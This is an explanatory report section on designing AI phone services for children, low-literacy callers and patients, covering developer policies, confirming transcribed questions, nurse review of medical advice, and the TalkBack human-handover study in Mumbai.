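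Developers' rules for young users only partly fit calls in which a child picks up the phone. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) covers ages 13 to 17, but a child who picks up her grandmother's phone may be seven. According to the company's release notes, models should encourage teenagers to involve trusted adults and make clear that AI cannot replace real-world care. Anthropic has extra requirements for products that serve minors, but the operator of a blood pressure service may not consider it such a product.

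If the speaker sounds like a child, the AI should ask for an adult, and should not accept the child's permission or leave a private message. In an emergency, such as when a child says that her brother has swallowed some tablets or that someone at home is hurting her, the AI should connect her to a person immediately. Asking for an adult first could delay help for her brother or, if she is being hurt, put her in danger.

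### Advice she cannot check in writing

A caller can't see how the software transcribed her question, so the AI should begin its answer by repeating the question. If she asked about growing mushrooms, a short phrase such as "You asked about mosquitoes" lets her catch the mistake before she follows the wrong advice.

In one *Model Spec* example, a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. The model should say that it can't read the label and ask for the name rather than guess that the pill is ibuprofen. The same approach works well on the phone, where a patient who describes "the small white ones" gives the AI even less information. OpenAI ranks a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hesitant wrong answer or no answer. That ranking particularly suits callers with low literacy, who have few other sources of information.

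The AI should give instructions one at a time and ask the caller to repeat any number she will act on, such as how many capfuls of pesticide to mix into a tank. It can also tell her how to check the number, such as by asking a neighbour to read the figure on the bottle. If she rings back to hear the advice again, the operator should replay the original answer, because the model might word a new one differently or change the amount.

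Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review an AI's recommendation before it reaches a patient if it interprets her symptoms or changes her medicine. The patient must also know that AI helped produce it. General information, such as how blood pressure tablets work, is exempt. A voice agent built on Claude could therefore explain why doctors prescribe the tablets, but if a patient asks whether to stop taking hers because she feels dizzy, a nurse must review the AI's answer before the patient hears it.

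### Handing over to a person

An AI can easily promise to involve a person, but the operator will find that promise harder to keep. TalkBack, the service in Mumbai, offers the best evidence of what happens when people can choose to ask a person. In April 2019, Reitmaier and colleagues put ten talking boxes in shops in Dharavi, a very large informal settlement where many residents read little. Anyone could ask a question in Hindi, and Google's voice assistant replied. The box then asked, "Did this answer your question?" Users who pressed "no" could press zero to send the question to a person and get a four-digit code for collecting the answer later.

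Over 25 days, people asked 4,018 questions. They rated 1,366 of the machine's answers as good and 1,596 as poor, and left the rest unrated. After a poor answer, they chose to send the question to a person 1,132 times (71%), knowing that a stranger would hear them. The researchers listened only to those recordings. At the time, technology companies were being criticized for letting staff secretly listen to users.

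The 71% probably overstates how many people wanted human help. About a third of the forwarded recordings were blank, noisy or unintelligible, and some of the many children may have pressed zero to see what it did. When a recording did contain a question or request, human responders gave a relevant reply 84% of the time, compared with 19% for Google's assistant. The comparison is somewhat biased against the assistant because it includes only questions where users had already rejected its answer.

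Users collected the human answers to 187 questions, about 17% of those they had sent. They came back for the answers to 324 questions, but in 137 of those cases they left without one. The answers took 55 minutes to arrive on average, counting those that nobody collected, and one sent overnight took more than ten hours. Shopkeepers reported that even ten minutes was too long. In an earlier version of the service that offered only human answers, users had collected 45% of them. Reitmaier and colleagues suspect that an instant reply from a machine, even a poor one, made people less willing to wait.

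Workload doesn't seem to explain the delay. Ten people shared about 45 questions a day, fewer than five each, but they answered whenever it suited them. They received about $140 each, which comes to roughly $1.20 per question sent and $7.50 per answer collected. A clinic could spend the same money better by having one nurse available at fixed hours and telling callers the hours.

The code was another obstacle. Some shopkeepers wrote it down for users, but this helps little if the user can't read numbers, and it is awkward if she doesn't want the shopkeeper involved. A phone service can avoid codes by calling the person back, as long as it asks when she will have the phone and whether anyone else may take the message.

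Five months later, Reitmaier and colleagues tried to shorten the wait by searching a library of earlier human answers. The box introduced each one as a previous, related answer, so users knew it wasn't a reply to them. Users were satisfied with the answers to 34% of the 363 questions that produced a match, dissatisfied with 46%, and didn't rate the rest. A patient can listen to old answers while she waits for a nurse to ring, but she still needs the nurse for questions about her own tablets.

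TalkBack suggests that people will use a choice between a machine and a person if the operator offers it just after the machine has failed them, but that many will give up if the person is slow to answer. An operator that can't provide someone quickly should have the AI say so: "No nurse is free now. One can ring you after four o'clock today." If the symptoms sound urgent, the AI should tell the patient where to go instead of offering a callback.

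When the nurse comes on the line, she should give her name and say that she is a person. A patient who never realised that the first voice was a computer has no reason to notice the change, and one who did may think she is still talking to it. If the AI told the nurse anything important, she should also repeat it and ask the patient whether it is right.
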